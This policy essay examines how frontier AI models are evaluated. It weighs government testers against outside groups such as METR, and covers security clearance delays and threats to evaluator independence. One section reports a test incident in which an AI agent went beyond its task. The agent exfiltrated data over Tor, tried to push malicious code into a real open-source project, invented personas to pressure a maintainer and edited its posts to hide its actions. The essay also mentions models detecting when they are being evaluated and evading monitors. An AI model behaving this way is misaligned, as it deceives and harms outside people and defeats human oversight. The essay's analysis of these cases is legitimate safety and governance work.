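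AISI's latest findings concern monitors, which are usually second AI models that read an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, and try to stop it before it does harm. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, a model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the research.

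Government testers have no special way to solve this problem. If the state owned the developer, though, they could study the model's activations and training records without negotiating with a company.

### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent in one of AISI's cyber tests had been trying to put malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI disclosed this in August and describes it in detail in its *Incident Report* (2026).

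The researchers were comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge. They did 122 runs across seven models, with the developers' cyber filters off and the open internet available, so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

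Mythos 5 therefore misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. That rate could be misleading because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused its accounts.

In the most serious case, the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

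AISI accepted much of the blame. Errors in some prompts made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, although the agent also broke the rules in runs where the instructions were sound. Nobody had told it not to deceive people or act against targets on the internet. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough. It also had no monitoring designed to watch tests live, so the behaviour, which began on 25 July, continued for up to three days before the general security system raised an alarm. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

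UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. It could then resume most of its testing. Three weeks later it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

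Private evaluators have made similar mistakes. The security company Irregular admitted in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some of its test environments had unintended internet access and that models had used it to attack real systems. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber tests that one outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access.

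The incident is therefore a reason to have outsiders check officials' containment work, though it doesn't suggest that officials are worse at containment than anyone else. AISI itself planned an independent review by METR, and other evaluators could learn from the mistake because AISI published it. After a similar mistake in a classified programme, the agency might fix its own systems while evaluators elsewhere kept making the same error.

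### Which risks each group covers

People often divide the work between governments, which test for weapons and hacking, and outside groups, which study deception and loss of control. The table compares that division with the public record.

| Risk | US agencies | AISI | Outside groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | CAISI and the NSA | Extensive testing | Irregular and others |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Part of CAISI's remit | Regular published work | SecureBio, for biology |
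| Nuclear weapons | NNSA, using classified knowledge | None in its list of publications | Little they can lawfully check |
| Deception and evaluation awareness | Not named in CAISI's remit for American models | Tests before release | Apollo Research and METR |
| Sabotage and loss of control | Not named in CAISI's remit for American models | Simulations and studies of monitoring | METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research |
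| Safety procedures inside companies | Little public work | Attacks on companies' monitors | METR and Apollo Research, from inside the companies |

In Britain the division has mostly disappeared, since AISI now studies nearly everything that METR and Apollo do. It remains clearer in the United States. CAISI's remit includes a search for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in the systems of foreign adversaries. CAISI has also written about agents that cheat on evaluations, and classified tests may go further than the public documents show. Still, the executive order behind those tests concerns cyber abilities, and little public evidence suggests that an American agency could replace Apollo's work on deception.

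The largest remaining gap is developers' internal use of models over weeks or months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its own agents use Mythos Preview widely. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, while Anthropic was monitoring the model's internal use. This supports Apollo's case against relying on late tests, whoever runs them.

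AISI recognises in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself, but it is offering companies advice and isn't trying to impose requirements. A government that owned the developer could station its testers there permanently, but they would then be monitoring their own employer.

### When the government owns the model

The tension between testing AI and promoting it already exists at CAISI, even though private companies own the models. In a March 2026 presentation from NIST (2026), CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, listed focus areas that included spreading AI through the US economy and shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". CAISI is also supposed to guard against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. These duties don't prove that it has ever softened a result, but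 they give it a reason to avoid making an American model look bad. That reason would be stronger if the government had built the model itself.

An agency can also become a customer for the kind of system it checks. Since August 2025, the NNSA's Los Alamos laboratory has run OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified supercomputer for national security research, according to NNSA (2025). This probably makes the laboratory's scientists better judges of what the models can do, but it may also make them reluctant to report a problem that would end their access.

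The Federation of American Scientists objects to accepting AI's high-stakes results on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify. If one government trained a model, tested it and decided whether to use it, everyone else would have to rely largely on that kind of faith.

Defenders of official testing can reply that a government has many agencies, so one could build the model and another could test it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for regulating private developers, would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels covering weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the plan also adds independent examiners inside the companies, so even it doesn't rely on the agencies alone.

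Agencies do disagree about AI. In April 2026 the NSA was still using Anthropic's Mythos model although its parent department, the Pentagon, had warned that it was a security risk, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports. This only weakly supports the reply, because the Pentagon's objection concerned its dispute with the supplier more than the results of any safety test, and its warning didn't stop the NSA.

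The same dispute shows how quickly a president can override the agencies. By early March, Trump had told them all to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) raised the possibility that the order would affect the nuclear classifier work. If every tester answers to the president, one instruction can end all their checks, and a president who had staked a great deal on a state-owned model might be tempted to give it.

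Congress has faced a similar problem with nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and moved regulation to a separate commission. For the government's own weapons plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. The board's experts can inspect secret sites and publish recommendations, and the energy secretary must respond but may reject them. A similar board for AI would be a much better check than a colleague in another department, because it would have its own legal mandate and a duty to speak publicly.

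A friendly government could provide a check from outside the president's chain of command. Britain's AISI has tested several models with CAISI, and its staff would have less reason than American officials to protect an American state project. However, Washington would have to agree to share the model, and Britain might not want to publish bad news about the model if doing so could damage a close intelligence relationship.

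Separate agencies can also check one another only if each has the right skills. After AISI's incident, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that detecting problems after they occurred would not be enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The NCSC knew how to help secure the test systems, but AISI turned to METR for the independent review. To manage without outsiders, the American government would need a second agency that understood deceptive models as well as METR or Apollo does. AISI's growth suggests that a government could build one in two or three years, mostly by hiring people from the universities, companies and non-profits it wanted to exclude.

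## Whether outsiders could be cleared in time

If an American official wanted METR or Apollo Research to examine a classified model, the evaluators' staff would first need security clearances. They would probably be cleared as contractors' employees, who currently wait six to eight months.

### How long a clearance takes

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that a contractor's employee waits an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a first Secret one, according to DCSA's latest figures. For Top Secret, it takes an average of 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate the applicant and 126 to reach a decision. At that pace, a METR researcher who applied on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, would have received a decision on 31 January 2027.

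The figures for the whole government look much better. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives averages of 148 days for Top Secret-level cases and 85 for Secret-level ones in the first three months of 2026, down from 206 and 122 a year earlier. The council, which runs the government's vetting reforms, is aiming for 75 and 40 days. But its averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases and combine contractors with civil servants and the armed forces. According to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026), the data include so many military recruits that they differ greatly from the contractor figures.

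It is hard to tell whether contractors' waits are getting shorter, because the way they are measured has changed. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave averages of 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret at the end of 2025, but those figures left out the slowest tenth of cases. DCSA now counts every case, which would have raised the averages even if the waits had stayed the same.

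Older figures are even less reliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked data from seven agencies and found that 86% of the timeliness figures analysed were wrong, about a third of them by 20% or more. Much of what officials told Congress and the public about 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Officials said they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards.

DCSA's backlog of investigations fell sharply in 2025 and then began to grow again. At the end of that year it stood at about 117,000 cases, 56% fewer than in January 2025, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026). The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts the low point at 98,000 in January 2026 and the total for April to June at more than 152,000, but its main report gives 121,000 for the same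 quarter. Part of the increase came from alerts that automated checks had raised about people who already held clearances, since investigators had to follow them up.

Those automated checks are part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, the reform programme that the council began in 2018. It replaces periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking records on cleared people. The reform also depends on a new computer system that the Defense Department had expected to finish in 2019. In February, GAO told a House subcommittee that the government had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the ones it replaces, and expected to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031 (Czyz, 2026, *Personnel Vetting*). GAO judged the cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. The council has moved completion of the whole reform from 2026 to 2028.

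Officials hope AI will speed up clearances. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) quoted a DCSA official on using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human (*AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Faster checks would shorten the wait, but for contractors the decision now takes longer than the investigation. In a plan also issued in June, DCSA (2026) promised that people would still make every decision about whom to trust.

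Government recruits also have to wait, even though their sponsor is the agency that wants to employ them. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which was rebuilding its workforce after cuts, had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, according to its chief.

### The organisation, the room and the programme

An evaluator's employer would also need a facility clearance, and DCSA publishes no average time for one. The only estimate seems to be in ISI's *The Facility Clearance Bottleneck*, and it is weak evidence because ISI is developing software to help applicants. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that DCSA handles 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete.

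MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) has better evidence on the other steps. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, gathered evidence from 105 organisations in the second half of 2025. Most were contractors or represented them, so they had reasons to complain, but many described the same delays. For intelligence work, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* gives an average time for job applicants, which is only a rough guide for outside evaluators.

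| Approval | Published time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | 120 to 180 days or more | ISI's estimate |
| Review of foreign ownership or influence | Commonly 40 weeks or more | MITRE's interviews |
| Accreditation of a new secure room | Several months to over a year | MITRE's interviews |
| Permission to share an existing secure room | Up to 52 weeks | MITRE's questionnaire |
| An intelligence agency's full vetting | 9 to 12 months | U.S. Intelligence Community's average |
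| Admission to a special access program | No average appears to be public | – |

Some of these waits come one after another. MITRE notes that an organisation has to be found eligible before it can submit its employees for clearance. If ISI's estimate is right, a new evaluator would need roughly 12 to 14 months after somebody agrees to sponsor it to get its first ordinary researcher a Top Secret clearance, and longer if DCSA had to examine its foreign funding.

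DCSA plans to speed this up considerably. It aims to finish vetting an organisation, including its foreign ties, within 14 days in 90% of cases and within 30 days in the rest. This depends on a new system due by the end of September 2027.

### Why one agency may reject another's approval

An evaluator who already held a clearance could avoid most of the wait. Within the Defense Department, officials accept a person's existing clearance in about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Moving between departments is less predictable. Agencies are supposed to honour each other's clearances, but they can refuse if the clearance was temporary or came with a waiver, or if new information has raised concerns. Some also insist on their own polygraph test. GAO found in 2024 that the government had no reliable data on how often agencies accept each other's decisions.

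Organisations can end up repeating an approval process because agencies use different names for the same approval. MITRE describes a company that an intelligence agency had already found eligible. When a military department asked for its facility clearance, the company didn't know it already had one under another name, and went through the entire process again.

Secure rooms cause more serious disputes. Under government policy, a room accredited by one authority should be acceptable to the others, but officials differ in how they read the standards, what paperwork they expect and how much risk they will accept. Interviewees told MITRE about rooms that had operated for years and suddenly needed revalidation because staff from another service were going to use them. Even inside a shared room, cleared people may be unable to log on to the network they need. An AI evaluator without that access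 could not test the model, which would be on the network.

ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert from continuous vetting can stop a cleared person from moving into a special access program, and that contractors have no reliable timeline for when DCSA will resolve the alert.

### Set against a 30-day review

The average Top Secret clearance case takes eight times as long as the 30 days the government has to review a covered model. An evaluator who applied when a model arrived would miss that model's review and probably the reviews of the next model or two. AISI, for example, was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and published results on GPT-6 Astra in September.

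This comparison makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because most of the delay occurs only once. Evaluators cleared in January could take part in every later review until their contract ended. Thirty days would also be generous by current standards, since some outside testers have had less than a week before a release. A government might use its own copy of a model for years, so a late finding could still lead officials to restrict it. Slow clearances would keep outsiders away from the first few models and from any emergency, but they wouldn't be a good reason to exclude outsiders from a permanent programme.

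### A team of six

METR has six people working inside Anthropic, and Apollo planned to send six to OpenAI, so six is a realistic team size. If each member of a six-person team has a 90% chance of being cleared by a certain date, and the cases are independent, the chance that all six are cleared by then is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. For a 90% chance that the whole team is cleared by that date, each member's chance would have to be above 98%.

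The team could still do a lot with one person missing, and there is an 89% chance that at least five of the six are ready. Putting forward eight people would give it a 96% chance of having at least six, but contractors are not allowed to build up a reserve of cleared staff, so DCSA might ask why the other two needed access.

The cases wouldn't be independent, because all six people would need the same facility clearance. If there is a 70% chance that it arrives in time, and each person then has a 90% chance of being cleared in time, the chance of a full team drops to 37%. The chance of having nobody rises from one in a million to 30%, which is probably the bigger worry for an agency planning a test.

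If two of the six are foreign citizens, they can't get a Top Secret clearance, so the team can have at most four people, and the chance of having all four is 66%. Two in six is a plausible share. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that among the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had first degrees from China than from the United States. A first degree isn't the same as citizenship, but it suggests how international the field is.

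How much the team loses depends on which two people they are. Imagine that the six specialise as follows:

- building long tasks for AI agents
- testing a model's hacking skills
- reviewing monitoring and safety procedures
- statistics
- reading a model's activations
- fine-tuning models to bring out hidden abilities

If the statistician and the hacking specialist are the foreign citizens, the agency can probably lend the team replacements from its own staff. If the last two people on the list are the foreign citizens, the team can still send prompts, run agents and read logs, but it has nobody to study the model's internals. It would then struggle to detect the kind of unspoken evaluation awareness that Anthropic found in Mythos Preview's activations. The two excluded researchers could write analysis software for their colleagues, who might not be allowed to show them the error message if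 it crashed on the secret model.

If the model were only Secret, the two might qualify for a Limited Access Authorization.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Under Executive Order 12968, an agency can grant temporary eligibility, or an interim clearance, in exceptional circumstances when official work can't wait for the investigation to finish. Officials first review the applicant's questionnaire and run basic checks, and they can withdraw access at once if a problem turns up. Interim clearances are the most useful remedy for an ordinary Secret model. They work less well for the most sensitive models, because an interim Secret clearance doesn't cover Restricted Data, and the officials in charge of SCI and special access programs decide for themselves whether to accept an interim clearance.

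A preliminary determination lets someone start a job before vetting is complete, but it doesn't by itself give them access to classified information. The Performance Accountability Council reports that agencies take an average of 24 days to make one for the most sensitive jobs, and that about 80% of people going through vetting can start work before a final decision.

**One-time access.** The same executive order allows an agency to give a cleared person temporary access at a higher level. The need must not be expected to recur, the access can last no more than 180 days, and a written record must identify the information. This could get a researcher with a Secret clearance into a Top Secret test fairly quickly, but it does not help someone who has never held a clearance.

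Officials have sometimes let people without full clearances attend classified briefings. In February 2018, the Department of Homeland Security and intelligence agencies gave such state election officials one-day permission to hear secret information about threats to elections. In one day, an AI expert could review a test plan or read some worrying transcripts, but could not carry out a proper evaluation.

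The government could clear a standing pool of evaluators before it needed them. Many people are already eligible for access to secrets but don't currently have any, and continuous vetting makes it easier to keep them eligible. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government on secret problems since 1960, is a good precedent. The FFRDCs in the Federation of American Scientists' proposal would also serve as a pool, though of their own employees.

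An agency would have to set up the pool, since METR can't get clearances in advance on its own. The agency could appoint evaluators as special government employees, who can work for it for up to 130 days a year. They would count as officials on those days, which undermines the point of bringing in outsiders. If the agency chose them years ahead, their expertise might be out of date by the time it needed them.

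The government could extend the Department of Homeland Security's clearance programme for infrastructure operators to AI evaluators, who could then be cleared without a classified contract.

Clearing outsiders can be slow even with strong political support, as the Department of Homeland Security found with state election officials. The government designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, and the department offered clearances to about 150 state officials. In March 2018, Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen told senators that only about 20 of them had received one.

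These clearances are also of limited use outside the department. MITRE quotes the federal rule that an organisation's approval under the department's infrastructure programme is not equivalent to a facility clearance, and other agencies don't have to accept it as one. An evaluator could therefore be cleared to hear about an attack on the power grid but unable to test the Pentagon's model.

### What money can and can't fix

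A donor's money could considerably shorten an evaluator's wait for clearances. Many applications come back because of avoidable mistakes, so hiring a specialist adviser might save weeks or months. The evaluator could also hire Americans who already hold clearances, although it would compete with defence companies for them. Replacing its foreign grants with American ones could make the review of foreign influence easier. The government could pay for more staff to decide cases.

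Money can also provide secure rooms. In September, the Defense Department announced about 50 mobile ones around the country for companies that can't afford their own (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026, *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors*). An evaluator whose facility clearance doesn't allow it to store classified information on its own premises could use one, but it would still need that clearance, and therefore a sponsor. A mobile room also might not have the computing power to study a large model's internals.

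Donors can't make an agency sponsor an evaluator. Companies told MITRE that contracting officers were often too busy to sponsor newcomers, had no training in how to do it, or preferred to leave it to large contractors. Agencies also rarely issued the form that justifies a company's need for access before awarding the contract. Training and more staff would solve some of these problems, but they wouldn't persuade an official who didn't want METR to see the model.

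A cleared developer could act as sponsor, but smaller companies warned MITRE that this can give the sponsor access to their proprietary information. An evaluator's most valuable information includes its unpublished tests, and a developer that saw them could train its model to pass them.

Need-to-know also depends on whether officials are willing to grant it. An official can decide in an afternoon that an evaluator's work serves a government purpose, or may never do so. An agency that wants a specialist's help can usually find a way to get it, as OpenAI's plan to involve cleared safety researchers in its Pentagon work suggests.

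Congress could require agencies to sponsor outside evaluators. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to this, but it would require outside assessments only where feasible. An agency that didn't want them could cite the eight-month wait for a clearance to argue that they weren't feasible.

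## Whether a cleared evaluator could stay independent

A contractor's employee waits about eight months for a first Top Secret clearance, and the government can suspend it in a day. An evaluator who reported that a classified model was unsafe would be criticising the people who decide whether evaluators keep their access. The evaluator would be aware of this while writing the report, even if nobody made a threat.

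Officials could revoke one researcher's clearance, or suspend the facility clearance, which would cut off the whole organisation. They could also decide that the team no longer needed the information, leave the team off the access list for the next program, or let its contract run out. These last three steps might never look like punishment, and the evaluator would struggle to prove that they were.

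People who lose a clearance have some protection. Executive Order 12968 entitles them to a written explanation, the documents behind the decision as far as security allows, a lawyer at their own expense and an appeal to a panel. An agency head can withhold any of these steps by certifying that it would damage national security. The order provides no similar appeal when an official decides not to invite a cleared evaluator back.

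### What the courts will review

In the leading case, the Supreme Court had to decide whether the Merit Systems Protection Board could examine the Navy's reasons for denying a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base in Bremerton, Washington. The Navy had denied the clearance because of his criminal record and drinking problems, then dismissed him because his job required one. Federal employees can usually challenge a dismissal before the board.

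In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the merits of the Navy's decision to deny Egan a security clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that nobody has a right to a clearance, that the president's authority over secrets comes from the Constitution, and that predicting whether someone might betray them is a job for security specialists. The board could still check whether Egan's job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied him one, and whether he had received the procedures he was due. Justice Byron White argued in dissent that the civil service laws already protected sensitive information without depriving employees of a hearing on the real reasons for their dismissal.

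Government lawyers often cite *Egan* as if it put every clearance decision beyond the courts. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, written for the Law Library of Congress, argued that this reading is too broad because the case concerned what Congress had meant in a statute. The study covered more than 180 later decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). Blackmun wrote in *Egan* that courts hold back "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress could give evaluators a right of review.

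It is less clear whether courts can review claims that a clearance decision violated someone's constitutional rights. Four months after *Egan*, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. Lower courts have disagreed about how far that ruling applies to clearances as well as dismissals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes the question as a recurring source of confusion. It discusses a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency employee who sued the agency, alleging that it had revoked his clearance because of his wife's religion and associations. The appeals court refused to review the decision, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

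Courts are more willing to enforce an agency's procedures than to overturn its clearance decisions. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reported that in July 2026 a divided appeals court upheld an order requiring the CIA and the intelligence director's office to let officers appeal their dismissals. The agencies had fired them over their assignments to diversity and accessibility work. A court might therefore order a hearing for an evaluator who lost a clearance, even if no judge would order the agency to give it back.

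### The clearances withdrawn in 2025

In 2025, Trump used clearances against critics on a scale that *Egan* had not dealt with. One of them was Chris Krebs, who had led the government's cybersecurity agency until Trump fired him in November 2020 for rejecting claims that the election had been rigged. On 9 April 2025, Trump revoked Krebs's clearance and ordered an investigation of his time in office. He also suspended the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, pending a review of whether their access was in the national interest.

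SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it did not expect a material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later to fight the order, but neither he nor the company appears to have challenged it in court. On the same day as the Krebs order, Trump issued a similar one against Miles Taylor, another former official who had criticised him, and named the University of Pennsylvania among the organisations associated with Taylor. If a government did this to an AI evaluator, researchers could lose their access because of something a colleague had written.

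The law firms had more to lose. Trump issued orders against several that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. The orders threatened to suspend their lawyers' clearances, keep them out of government buildings and cancel their clients' government contracts. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and each won before a different judge. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge John Bates found that the administration had targeted the firm because of its causes, its clients and a lawyer it had once employed.

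Nine other firms settled and together offered nearly $1 billion in free legal work, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*. So about 70% of these 13 firms gave in, although every firm that fought won in the trial court. The firms faced more pressure than the loss of a few clearances, but they were also much richer than any AI evaluator.

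Mark Zaid's case is the closest to an evaluator's because he needs a clearance for work that often involves criticising the government. He is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, including one whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In March 2025, Trump told every department and agency head to revoke the clearances of Zaid and others. ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) names Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris and Joe Biden among the others.

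On 23 December, Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore Zaid's clearance. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025) quotes his finding that the case involved "the government's retribution against a lawyer because he represented whistleblowers". The ruling did not protect the 14 other people the order targeted, according to the Associated Press report *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (Cappelletti, 2025). *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in January the government agreed to comply with the ruling while it appealed, but left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would revoke the clearance again for new reasons.

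Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reported that on 2 March 2026 the government told the court it would drop its appeal in the law firms' cases, then changed its mind, and the court let the appeal continue. The same three judges heard the firms' and Zaid's cases on 14 May. Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, reported that a government lawyer told them courts could not review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason, even race or religion. Law & Crime's *'A blank check for forbidden government retaliation'* reported that Zaid's lawyer called this "a blank check for forbidden government retaliation". There was no public ruling as of August.

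Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* reported that the judges also asked the government about the difference between national security and the "national interest". The distinction would matter a lot to evaluators. *Egan* was about whether a person could be trusted with secrets, but a president who could withdraw clearances in the national interest might take one away from a trustworthy evaluator whose findings reflected badly on an important AI project.

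Zaid and the law firms could point to grievances stated openly in the orders against them. Most evaluators would lack that advantage. An official who wanted to remove a METR researcher could cite a foreign collaborator or a grant from abroad. The clearance guidelines treat both as legitimate concerns, and under *Egan* a court would be very unlikely to ask whether they were the real reason. Even with strong evidence, Zaid waited nine months for the injunction, far longer than the 30 days allowed for reviewing a covered model.

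Courts may also defer to the government's security judgements about a whole company. On 25 September 2026, a divided panel of the same appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. That case did not involve clearances.

Krebs, Zaid and the firms lost clearances, or faced losing them, because of politics. None had just reported a bad test result, so the government's treatment of its own technical critics is better evidence of how officials would treat an evaluator who had.

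### JASON

JASON, an advisory group of scientists, is probably the nearest thing to a cleared METR. Its members have jobs elsewhere, usually at universities, and do most of their classified work together over the summer. They choose new members themselves. Government agencies pay for the studies through MITRE, which manages the contract. The agencies also usually propose the questions, but JASON can turn a study down.

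JASON's members have often told sponsors things they did not want to hear. In 1966 they concluded that bombing North Vietnam was doing little to stop the flow of soldiers and supplies to the south. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara took this seriously, but President Lyndon Johnson continued the bombing. In 2006, JASON reviewed research on the plutonium cores of US nuclear weapons and agreed that most types would last at least 100 years. This weakened the case for the NNSA's plan to build a large new factory for replacement cores. The NNSA still hired JASON for later work.

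Sponsors have nevertheless dropped JASON twice. In 2002, the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted the group to accept members he had proposed. JASON insisted on choosing its own, and DARPA ended its support. Another Pentagon office took over the contract within months. The dispute is good evidence that JASON valued its independence and that it needed another sponsor to preserve it.

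In March 2019, the Pentagon's research office, then under Michael Griffin, told MITRE to close down the JASON contract by the end of April. The Pentagon said it now needed only one study and that ending the arrangement made economic sense. Some outsiders suspected that officials were tired of sceptical advice, but no document has shown this. The NNSA then gave the group a contract that kept it going into 2020. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, Congress told the defense secretary to seek JASON's advice on a continuing basis through a different Pentagon office. JASON has since worked for civilian agencies too, and in 2024 it produced a report on research security for the National Science Foundation.

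JASON's members can be frank because they don't depend on it for a living. A physics professor who loses a JASON contract still has a teaching job. METR's researchers evaluate models full time, and if most frontier models became secret, they would have much less other work to return to after losing a similar contract.

### The Pentagon's weapons tester

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it doubted that the armed services were testing their own weapons honestly. The director works inside the Pentagon but does not answer to the officials who develop or buy weapons. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and Congress funds the office through the defence budget. The law requires the office to oversee realistic tests of major weapons, and the director can extend that oversight to other systems.

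The director also has more power than most advisers. By law, a major weapon cannot go beyond limited production until the director has reported to the congressional defense committees on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon works. The director's annual report goes to Congress and the defense secretary at the same time, so the secretary cannot quietly withhold it.

For years, the office used these powers against the F-35 fighter, the Pentagon's most expensive weapon. Michael Gilmore, its director from 2009 to 2017, kept his job even though he repeatedly reported serious faults in the aircraft and disputed the Marine Corps' claim that a 2015 exercise had been a proper operational test. The Pentagon did not approve full production until March 2024, partly because the required tests were late, but by then it had bought hundreds of aircraft under "limited" production.

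In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its former strength, and ended its contractor support. He said the cuts would remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year. News reports linked the decision to the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome, Trump's missile-defence programme, but the Pentagon denied the link.

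The law requires the office to have "sufficient" staff but gives no number, so Hegseth could halve the staff and still say he was complying. He also left the office's duties in place, which may be worse for an evaluator than abolition, because an understaffed office can keep signing reports and readers may assume it has checked as thoroughly as before.

### Dependence on developers

An evaluator without a clearance isn't fully independent either. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and also argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accounting firm would normally take an auditor off a case for living with or dating the people under audit.

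Gyges points out that the free model use METR receives is very valuable, since companies sell it. METR has also received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, which was funded by Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR but admits there is no proof. A grant that passes through another organisation is weak evidence of control, although this one does show how small the circle of AI safety funders is.

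Gyges adds that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to check a company of thousands. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, and six people work inside Anthropic. They could investigate a few important questions well but could hardly watch the whole company.

The law professor Evelyn Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines the conflict-of-interest standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Most importantly, Bak-Coleman argues that no such standard can remove the fear of losing future access. Evaluators who want to be invited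 back therefore have a reason to be lenient, even if they comply with the standard.

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited any model or was providing meaningful oversight. Its main aim was to develop methods that a government, a company or another evaluator could use. The statement answers the charge that METR pretends to be a regulator, but less well now that Amodei has given embedded evaluators the job of verifying a company's safety practices.

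METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a better reply. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An evaluator eager to please its host would probably have said so less plainly.

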